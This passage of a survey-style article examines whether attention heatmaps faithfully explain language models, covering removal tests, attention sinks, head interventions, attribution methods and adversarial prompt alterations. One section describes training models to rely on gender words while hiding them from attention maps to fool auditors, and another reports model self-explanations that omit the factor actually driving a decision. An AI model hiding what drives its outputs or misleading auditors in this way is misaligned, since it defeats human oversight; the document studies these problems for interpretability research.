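| Gradient score | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |

For sentiment, attention was clearly better than random, and the gradient score was slightly worse. For factual questions about a passage, the gradient score did much better, and attention barely beat random. An evaluation on film reviews alone would have made attention look like the better explanation. These results contradict Serrano and Smith's less directly than they seem to, because the gradient score here measures sensitivity to a word's vector, while theirs measured sensitivity to its attention weight.

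Averages can hide such differences. In the corrected comprehensiveness test on the same model, attention averaged 0.768 over five datasets, below random scores at 0.779 and Grad-ELLM at 0.919. But the yes-or-no questions dominated these averages because they produced much larger values than the other datasets. Without them, attention averaged 0.567, above Grad-ELLM at 0.550 and random scores at 0.502. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention had the best average sufficiency of all the methods and was a close second to Grad-ELLM in comprehensiveness.

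Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments remove different things. When Huang and Chan zeroed word vectors, the model normally recomputed its attention weights for the altered text and could draw on other words instead. In a separate test, they kept the weights from the original text, so only the content of the zeroed words was missing. In this test, five of the other eight methods had better average sufficiency than attention on the smaller Llama model. They conclude that some attended words have little effect on the output, although attention's score of 0.569 was much closer to the best score, 0.584, than to the 0.482 for random scores. Serrano and Smith instead removed attention weights and left every word's influence on the other positions in place. If the network mixes information between words, a classifier could therefore rely on "Leeds" and still give the same label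 after they removed all the attention on it.

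## Models trained to show misleading attention, and how people read heatmaps

A developer can train a classifier to rely on a word while giving it almost no attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this with words such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", which an auditor checking for gender bias would look for. The people who saw the resulting attention maps concluded that the classifier had not used gender.

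### A penalty on visible attention

Pruthi and colleagues listed the words they wanted to keep off the map, which they called "impermissible". They then added a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to minimize:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\alpha_i\Big),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of positions with impermissible words and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 4.6 if these words receive 99% of the attention, 0.69 if they receive 50%, and 0.01 if they receive 1%. The rest of the loss still rewards correct labels, so training favours a model that uses the words without attending to them.

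An auditor might check a transformer's heads one by one instead of averaging them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also tried penalizing whichever head gives the impermissible words the most attention. This worked about as well as penalizing the average across heads.

They chose four tasks in which a model needs the impermissible words to reach its best accuracy. One was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. They kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a strong clue. Another was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels based entirely on the pronouns. A third was to classify the sentiment of sentences about films. They added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each one and made the whole film sentence impermissible. The last was to predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school had accepted the student,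 and the impermissible words were the student's rank and percentile.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for $\lambda=1$, with the share of attention on the impermissible words in brackets. The BERT rows use the penalty on the average head.

| Task | Model | Without the words | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | Recurrent | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3%) | 96.7 (<0.01%) |
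| Surgeon or physician | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 (13.9%) | 97.2 (<0.001%) |
| Gender | Recurrent | 63.3 | 100 (96.8%) | 100 (<0.000001%) |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8 | 100 (80.8%) | 99.9 (<0.001%) |
| Film sentiment | Recurrent | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7%) | 61.0 (0.07%) |
| Film sentiment | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 (59.0%) | 90.6 (<0.001%) |
| Reference letters | Recurrent | 74.7 | 77.5 (4.9%) | 74.2 (<0.01%) |
| Reference letters | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 (2.6%) | 75.2 (<0.01%) |

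The gender task is the clearest proof, because no model without the pronouns came close to 100%. BERT kept its accuracy on all four tasks. The recurrent network lost 15.9 points on film sentiment, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that it was too small to learn both aims at once. They treat film sentiment as the only exception, but with this penalty the recurrent network also did no better on reference letters than a network without the ranks, so it may have stopped using them.

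They also manipulated a translation system, the kind of model where attention maps first became popular. The impermissible words for each German word were the English words it translates. A mild penalty cut the attention on them from 20.6% to 7.0%. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. A stronger penalty cut the attention to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, still above the 18.5 of a system with equal attention weights.

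### How the information got through

In the recurrent network, information moved to neighbouring positions before the attention step. After training the network on the gender task, Pruthi and colleagues set all attention on pronouns to zero, and the network still labelled over 99% of the biographies correctly. In simple copying and reordering tasks, some of the manipulated maps were off by only one or two positions, which also fits this explanation.

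A simpler model with no mixing between words dropped to about 50% in the same test, so it must have used the tiny weights that remained on the pronouns. Training had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, which offset the small weights. Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based scores would reveal this model's reliance on the pronouns, but not the recurrent network's. Deleting all the pronouns from the text and rerunning each model should reveal it in both.

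Pruthi and colleagues don't show how information from the impermissible words still reached BERT's prediction. They blocked attention between those words and the rest of the text in every layer, so only the classification token could draw on both. This rules out the easiest route, in which the two groups of words exchange information directly.

### Whether people noticed

Three graduate students looked at predictions from recurrent networks on the surgeon-or-physician task, 50 for each kind of attention map. They said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how much the highlighted words determined the model's predictions.

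| Attention map | "Yes, gender influenced it" | Trust in the highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

The adversary usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, and the students did not find this believable as an explanation. The model trained with the penalty still attended to words like "medicine", so its map looked reasonable.

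The study used only three students, although they agreed almost perfectly. It also doesn't establish how many predictions depended on gender, since a network without the gender words was right 93.3% of the time. The 0% is almost certainly too low, though the 66% may be too high.

### What a rigged model proves about ordinary ones

These results do not show that ordinary training makes a classifier's attention misleading. The ordinarily trained network put half its attention on gender words, and the students noticed. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), whose biographies Pruthi and colleagues used, had relied on attention in this way to check occupation classifiers for bias. The experiment gives developers little reason to stop doing so if they trained the model themselves without the attention penalty.

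An outside auditor, however, may not know what the training rewarded, and Pruthi and colleagues argue that any insight from attention weights depends on knowing this. A company could hide its model's use of gender by adding one term to the loss, and neither the attention map nor the model's accuracy would reveal it. This argument seems right to the extent that an audit relies on the map alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues more generally that examining attention weights cannot establish causes unless someone also intervenes on the model.

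Chrysostomou and Aletras classify the manipulation experiments as tests of plausibility, and note that other researchers advise caution because such tests don't measure faithfulness. This criticism is fair for the student study, which measured what people believed, but less fair for the training experiment, where the labels came from the pronouns and any accurate model had to use them. The training experiment proves that a map can be unfaithful, but it doesn't show how often ordinary maps are unfaithful.

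### Maps that people liked and the model contradicted

Developers can also train a model's attention without meaning to mislead anyone. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, built a recurrent network that detects how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", the feeling is positive, and "respect" is the word an annotator would mark as the reason. They penalized the network when its attention differed from an even spread over the marked words. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of news text, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, a collection of sentences about one thing being good or bad for another.

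Crowd workers then compared attention maps for MPQA sentences that both networks had labelled correctly. They found the trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary attention 87.9%. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, and the rest were ties.

To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and identified the word whose replacement lowered the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words someone would have to check, from the highest attention weight to the lowest, to find that word. If three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the last is the most influential, the count is three.

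On MPQA, checking words in order of their trained attention took 17 checks on average to find the word that mattered most to the network, more than a random order would take. The words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random order. Crowd workers nevertheless preferred these maps. The high ratings for both kinds of attention suggest that people will accept almost any map that highlights reasonable words.

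On GFBF, the same training made attention much more faithful. The number of checks fell from about 8.5 to 2.0 when the network's label was correct, and from 8.7 to 2.7 when it was wrong. Marking the reasons in just 100 examples produced most of this improvement. Zhong and colleagues suspect that results on GFBF and MPQA differ because of the annotations. The marked passages in GFBF average less than two words, while those in MPQA average more than four and include words the network may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The study's measure of influence, like the leave-one-out score, can miss repeated evidence.

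### Asking experts whether highlights help

User studies often measure whether people find a heatmap helpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by study design, such as randomized trial or systematic review. The experts saw the label that XLNet, a transformer, predicted and its probability. Most also saw the abstract with attention highlights. These showed attention from the model's last layer, averaged over heads.

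The experts gave the predicted probability an average rating above 4 out of 5 for every type of article. They rated the highlights much lower, and those ratings varied with how the researchers drew the highlights. For systematic reviews, the average was 2.58 for weights shown as background colour and 1.75 for weights shown as bars under the words. The experts liked the bars least, although bars are easier to read precisely.

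The weights came from the same model in both cases, so these ratings partly reflect how the weights were drawn. They also don't show whether the highlights helped anyone catch the model's mistakes. XLNet made few mistakes, with an F1 score of 0.97, so an expert who simply trusted a high probability would have done well.

### Predicting what the model will do

A stricter standard is whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. People predict a model's output without an explanation and then with one, and the explanation is good if their accuracy improves. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) credits this procedure to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and to Hase and Bansal (2020). For the review classifier that relies on "Leeds", a heatmap that colours only that word would pass this test, and one that colours "cold" and "rude" would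 fail it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this standard to explanations that language models write of their own answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

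$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 80% to 86% gives 0.30.

The explanations clearly helped, with scores ranging from 11% to 37%. But explanations by a different model that had given the same answer scored between 28% and 33%, only 2 to 4 points below the strongest models' explanations of their own decisions. So roughly nine tenths of the benefit required no access to the model that made the decision. An explanation can score well largely by stating sensible criteria that most models share, which makes a good score weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

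Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. This explanation, like the manipulated attention maps, left out gender. When the men and women were swapped, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men.

The benefit may also depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two models' explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Before the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations did not help five predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations had become specific, confident and often wrong.

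People seem to gain less from a model's explanations than other language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the question a second time. Language models given the same task gained about 15 or 30 percentage points in accuracy, depending on their strength, and agreed with the human predictions about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people in such tests.

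*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with written explanations. In an experiment with 308 people, the explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied the prediction standard to explanations that are closer to heatmaps. They used a method that changes parts of a text to find which most affect a model's answer. They put the top-ranked word or sentence into a fixed phrase such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are". Another language model then predicted the answer to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the change in its accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation.

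| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words did not help here, and naming the top three helped only slightly. This counts against word-level heatmaps, although a full heatmap also shows each word's position in the text and the other words' scores. The step-by-step reasoning again helped partly for reasons that had little to do with the particular model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the task was to predict Llama, and an average of 18.2 points when the task was to predict the other two models.

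Hong and Roth left out attention-based methods, partly because researchers still dispute whether attention is faithful. An attention map might work better on a task like the Leeds one, where a single word decides the label, than on questions about a passage, where seeing a word out of context does little to help a reader predict how the model will answer the next question.

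## Attention in current large language models

The 2019 debate was mostly about classifiers that give each text one label. A large language model generates its answer one token at a time, and every head computes new attention weights for each token. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so a 200-token answer produces 204,800 attention maps. After the first token, these maps also cover the answer so far, because each generated token becomes input for the next.

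### Output that becomes input

When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the word "black" supplies the meaning of "noir", but "Le chien est" also helps the model predict it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this example to argue that importance scores for generated text have no fixed meaning, and that anyone who presents them should first specify an "attribution contract". The contract has five parts: the quantity that the scores explain (such as a token's probability), what stays fixed, which output is in question, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

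To show that the last choice matters, Nguyen computed Integrated Gradients for OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words got 29% of the total, the question got 25%, the system prompt (which holds standing instructions) got 10%, and the tokens that mark the start of the text and the turns of the conversation got 36%. Nguyen then held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of the prompt's tokens correlated with the old one at just 0.63, and about half of the top five tokens changed.

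Nguyen warns of a "self-attribution fallacy", which is to conclude that the source document had nothing to do with an invented fact in a summary because the heatmap for that fact mostly highlights the summary's own preceding words. The heatmap shows only that those words helped predict the next token. To find out which part of the document contributed, one has to hold the preceding words fixed and score the document alone.

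These percentages are for gradients and short answers, and the split for attention could be quite different. But attention maps have a worse form of the same problem. Removing the generated words from a head's attention map and rescaling the rest doesn't change the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The map therefore gives the same ranking for both of Nguyen's questions, and at least one must be wrong when the correct rankings differ.

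### What outsiders can see

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini as proprietary models, and DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's LLaMA as open ones. Users of a proprietary model get its text and sometimes token probabilities, but no attention weights, so they cannot map its attention. They can still run a rough leave-one-out test by deleting a word from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. They could also run the prompt through an open model and map its attention, but the proprietary model may have reached the same answer in a different way.

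Even with an open model, the attention weights may not be stored. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each head has a grid of 100 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the grids of 1,024 heads would take up about 205 gigabytes. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention avoids this by never storing the full grid. Researchers who want the weights have to use slower code or recompute them from the hidden states. Recomputing them for only a few output tokens takes little memory, about 20 megabytes per token across all 1,024 heads.

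### Attention sinks

Researchers who have the weights of a current model usually find that most of its attention is on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* while trying to save memory in long conversations. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

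| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Xiao and colleagues found that a language model failed completely without the first four tokens of its input, but did nearly as well when line breaks replaced them. The content of these tokens therefore hardly mattered, and the researchers named them "attention sinks". In Llama-2-7B, a smaller model, more than half of the attention from the token at position 4,096 often went to the first token in every layer except the bottom two.

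Their explanation is the same one Clark and colleagues had suggested for BERT's separator token. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so attention that the head doesn't need has to go somewhere. In a text generator, the first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. This also explains the failure. If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and disappears, the other tokens' weights become 2.5 times as large, and the head adds far more of their content than it did during training.

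In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if its attention weight on the first token, averaged over all positions, was above 0.3. The table gives the share of such heads for inputs of 64 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
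| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Most heads still had sinks when the input was meaningless random tokens. Repeating one token removed the sinks in three of the models because those models represent position only through the distance between tokens. Identical tokens at the start of a text therefore all get identical vectors, and attention spreads evenly over them.

The share of heads that form strong attention sinks is different from the share of attention that the first token receives, though the two are easy to confuse. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 405B, 80% of heads form strong sinks and the first token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt. If 80% of the heads gave the first token a weight just above 0.3 and the others gave it nothing, it would receive only about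 24% of the attention.

### What the sinks do

Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gives it a high score, while its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token therefore acts as a sink, absorbing attention but adding little to the output, much like the separator in BERT. To test this, they trained small models with an extra learned key in each head whose value was fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. The model's loss was practically unchanged (3.72, compared with 3.73), so a sink can work without carrying any information.

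They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, so the weights need not sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total to make them sum to 1 again, the share rose to 30.2%. In a larger model with a billion parameters, the sigmoid reduced the share from 45.1% to 2.5%, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. This is strong evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 at least partly causes sinks.

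Barbero and colleagues argue that it can be useful for a head to do nothing. Each attention step mixes information between positions, and over many layers and long texts the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the first token leaves the vectors almost unchanged. When the researchers changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the change affected the other positions much more if the first token was missing.

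One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the first token otherwise. In one example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest. Heavy attention to the first token in this head's attention map therefore means that the head is idle.

Their mathematical argument also bears on attention maps. They derive an upper limit on how much the initial vector of token $i$ can affect the final vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers:

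$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\rVert\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the attention between two positions, summed over heads, with an allowance for the residual connection, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. The sum multiplies weights along paths, as attention rollout does. Because it gives only an upper limit, it can rule out a large influence when the weights along every path are small, but it can't show that a large influence exists. Even ruling one out is unreliable, since $C^L$ can be very large. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses words that affect the output by changing where heads attend.

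Barbero and colleagues call this behaviour "necessary for effective long-context learning". The sigmoid models cast some doubt on this because they did almost as well without sinks, although they were small and Gu and colleagues trained them on fairly short texts. A sigmoid head can stay idle by giving every token a small weight. The more defensible claim is that models need some way to keep a head idle and that, with a softmax, a sink is the easiest one to learn. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) limits its claim to the softmax, and its evidence comes from tasks that depend on a trigger, like the apostrophe in Gemma.

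Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep the softmax but multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. A gate near 0 removes nearly all of the head's output, so the head no longer needs a sink, and the sinks largely disappear. The model's attention maps should be easier to look at, but they can mislead in a new way. If a head puts a weight of 0.67 on "terrible" while its gate is 0.02, the map will show a dark "terrible" even though the head contributed almost nothing.

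### Removing the sink from a map

An attention map that includes the sink is often nearly blank apart from the first token. Sinks may be one reason the forbidden word in *Semantic Gravity Wells* received so little attention on average. The usual remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the other weights so that they sum to 1. In a single head, this changes the contrast but not the ranking of the words by weight. With several heads, the ranking can depend on whether one rescales before or after averaging the heads.

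Suppose a prompt consists of a first token followed by "terrible film overall", and two heads have these weights:

| | First token | terrible | film | overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Head B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Average, then drop and rescale | – | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Drop and rescale each head, then average | – | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

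Both maps come from the same weights, but "film" is the darkest word in one and "terrible" in the other. Rescaling each head separately after the sink is removed multiplies the remaining weights of head A by 20 and those of head B by only 1.25, so an almost idle head counts as much as an active one. Averaging the heads before rescaling avoids this and is usually the better choice, but the resulting map can still mislead because it leaves out the value vectors. Anyone who publishes a map without the sink should say how much attention they removed and at which step.

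Removing the sink from the model, rather than just from the attention map, changes how the model distributes attention. When Barbero and colleagues left the first token out of Gemma's input, attention in the heads they show became much more evenly spread. The resulting maps show how the model processes text without a sink, which is not how it normally works.

### Whether late positions still represent their words

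Dropping the sink does not correct for the mixing of words in earlier layers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, wanted to use attention to study how language models represent abstraction, for example that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog. They planned to look for attention heads that connect the two words. This requires the vector at the position of "dog" to still represent "dog" in later layers, so they tested that first.

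By the middle layers, a position's vector had become substantially less similar to the original vector of its word. Abdelhalim and colleagues then shuffled the word vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and redrew the maps, which still looked linguistically structured. The researchers concluded that they could not treat the relations in such maps as relations within the model, and the attention part of their project failed.

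The loss of similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vector can point in a new direction and still contain the word's identity in another form, as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT. Abdelhalim and colleagues also give no figures for the drop, and the only model they name is BERT, in an illustration, so it is hard to tell how well the result applies to current generative models.

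The second finding is more troubling for anyone who judges attention maps by eye, because the appearance of a map that looks just as meaningful after the words have been scrambled is no evidence that the model found a relation between them. But some of the structure that survived scrambling may be real. A head that always attends to the previous token will do so for any words, and Gu and colleagues found attention sinks even in random text. Abdelhalim and colleagues didn't measure how structured the maps looked, so their experiment can't distinguish such regularities from patterns that people only imagine.

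### Heads tested by intervention

Attention maps have been more useful for finding out what a particular head does. A researcher notices a pattern, guesses the head's function, and tests the guess by intervening. The researcher can switch the head off by replacing its output with zeros or an average, or use "patching", which means running the model on two prompts and inserting the head's output from one run into the other.

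Induction heads are the best-known example. If a text contains "Leeds United" and later "Leeds" again, an induction head at the second "Leeds" attends to "United" and makes the model more likely to write "United" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports that small models with only attention layers became much worse at using earlier text when the researchers switched off these heads. The paper's evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. Wu and colleagues (2024) identified "retrieval heads", which copy information from a long text into the answer. Models failed to find the relevant facts when the researchers switched off these heads, but not when they switched off other heads at random.

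In both cases the attention pattern suggested the head's function, and switching the head off provided the causal evidence. Attention maps succeeded here in helping to identify what a head does across many texts. But a word the head attends to wasn't necessarily the reason for a particular answer, since other heads may have produced that answer on their own.

In models that process images along with text, people can also check whether a head attends to the right part of a picture. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an approximate form of patching to rank heads by their effect on features that represent spatial relations such as "above". The top heads consistently attended to relevant regions, while the bottom heads, which served as a control, had diffuse or irrelevant attention. In this case, attention maps would have been useful to someone who knew which heads to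 look at.

Such heads can be difficult to find when many of them contribute to the same result. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), switching off any single head made no significant difference to the output for most samples. A head that makes no difference when switched off alone may still have contributed, because others can compensate. To reduce the effect of interactions between heads, the study switches off 75% of them at a time.

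### Why a head attends where it does

Intervening on an attention head shows what its output does, but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's first circuit-tracing method of 2025, which follows a model's computation from input to output, did not explain the attention weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

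They build on the idea that a model's vectors are approximately sums of "features", directions that correspond to recognizable properties such as "this is a place name". If $x_i=\sum_a f_a$ at the attending position and $x_j=\sum_b g_b$ at the attended one, the attention score splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW^Q)(x_jW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\sum_a\sum_b\frac{(f_aW^Q)(g_bW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

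In the "Leeds United" example, the score between the second "Leeds" and "United" might be 4.2. The pair "this word is Leeds" and "the previous word was Leeds" might contribute 4.0, and all the other pairs together 0.2. The head would then have attended to "United" mainly because it follows "Leeds", and the meaning of "United" would have mattered little. An attention map would shade "United" dark without showing this reason.

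This partly solves the problem of mixed positions, because it identifies which part of the information at a position attracted the attention. However, researchers have to learn the features with a separate model, and the features never fully reproduce the original vectors, so part of each score remains unexplained. The softmax also makes every weight depend on the scores of all the other positions. A word can receive a large weight because its own score is high or because the sink's score is low, and the breakdown of a single score can't distinguish the two. The method also needs full access to the model and takes far more work than colouring a sentence by its attention weights.

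### Learning how much to trust each head

A less computationally demanding approach still uses attention weights but does not treat all heads alike. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, about a report on an American football game. It answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards and listed his three distances. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25" in the report, while two other heads attended to unrelated passages. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

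Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$. The score of a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell}\sum_h\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid about half of the tokens at random, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and recorded how probable the original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens predicted that probability as well as possible.

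This also solves much of the problem that sinks cause. In the two-head example above, coefficients of 2 for head A and 0.1 for head B would give "terrible" a score of 0.104 and "film" 0.058. A head that gives most of its attention to the first token can still count heavily if its small remaining weights are informative, and the removal experiments show whether they are.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with three alternatives: averaged attention, gradient scores, and a method that fits new scores for each answer by repeatedly hiding parts of the source text. They measured how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the five highest-scoring sources are removed, and how well the scores predict the effect of hiding random sets of sources. They tested summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and also traced a reasoning model's answers back to its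 written thoughts.

AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on both measures. It roughly matched the method that repeats the removal experiments for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did very poorly. Learning the coefficients from general instructions worked about as well as learning them from the task itself. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread throughout the other two models, so one can't pick the same layers for every model.

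Learning AT2's coefficients takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times. For each answer, AT2 then takes less than half the time of one model run, even if it has to recompute the attention weights, and less than an eighth of the time of the backward pass needed to compute a gradient. Repeating the removal experiments takes at least 32 runs per answer for similar quality, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 answers. This makes sense for a company that wants to add citations to a service, but not for someone trying to explain a single output.

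Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve the model's answers to questions that required facts from two passages among many distractors. They kept only the passages with the highest scores and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they selected passages by averaged attention or with 32 removal experiments.

This is the best evidence that attention weights in current models contain faithful information about which words matter. But both the training and the main tests define influence as the effect of hiding text, so they share the weaknesses of other removal experiments. For example, the researchers hid tokens by blocking all attention to them, a condition the models had not been trained on. Each head also has the same coefficient for every text, although a head may be important for one text and irrelevant for another.

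*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found a benefit in treating heads differently. It uses attention to decide which tokens deserve credit when training a model to reason. The model trained with attention from specialized groups of heads scored 39.2 on average, compared with 36.6 when attention was averaged over all heads. This suggests that averaging discards useful information, although the experiment measured the trained model's performance and not the faithfulness of an explanation.

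*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies an approach like AT2's to models that reason about images. It trains a predictor to estimate, from every head's attention to a region of the image, what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, the predictor uses 1,152 numbers per region. Its training examples include only cases in which the model's final answer was correct, so it may be least reliable when the answer is wrong, which is when people most often want an explanation.

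## Heatmaps of prompts with typos, synonyms and added text

Researchers can compare heatmaps of a prompt with and without a typo to investigate why the typo makes a model fail. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *PromptRobust*, a large benchmark of altered prompts first released as PromptBench. They concluded that alterations draw a model's attention away from the words it needs, but their heatmaps don't show attention weights. When other researchers measured the weights in 2026, they found that moving attention away from unusual tokens made the answers worse.

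### How PromptRobust altered prompts

Zhu and colleagues distinguish the prompt, which is the instruction, from the sample it applies to. "Classify this review as positive or negative" is a prompt, and each review is a sample. They altered only the prompt, so a single bad instruction could spoil the answers for a whole dataset. For a prompt $P$, samples $x$ with correct answers $y$, and a model $f$ with loss $\mathcal L$, the aim is to find a permitted alteration $\delta$ that makes the total loss as large as possible:

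$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal C}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal L\big(f([P+\delta,\,x]),\,y\big).$$

The study used 13 datasets, with tasks from sentiment and translation to mathematics. On each dataset, it applied seven attacks to twelve prompts per model. Six prompts only described the task, and six also gave the model a role. Three of each kind included three worked examples. Five models would make 5,460 altered prompts, but two of them gave meaningless output on four datasets, and excluding those cases leaves 4,788.

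They measured the damage with the performance drop rate, the share of its clean score that a model loses when it gets the altered prompt:

$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered prompt}}{\text{score with the clean prompt}}.$$

A fall from 80% to 60% gives a drop rate of 0.25, and a negative rate means the alteration improved performance. The table shows how each attack changed the prompt "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem" and the attack's average drop rate over all models and datasets.

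| Level | Attack | Example of the change | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | "instructorr" | 0.21 |
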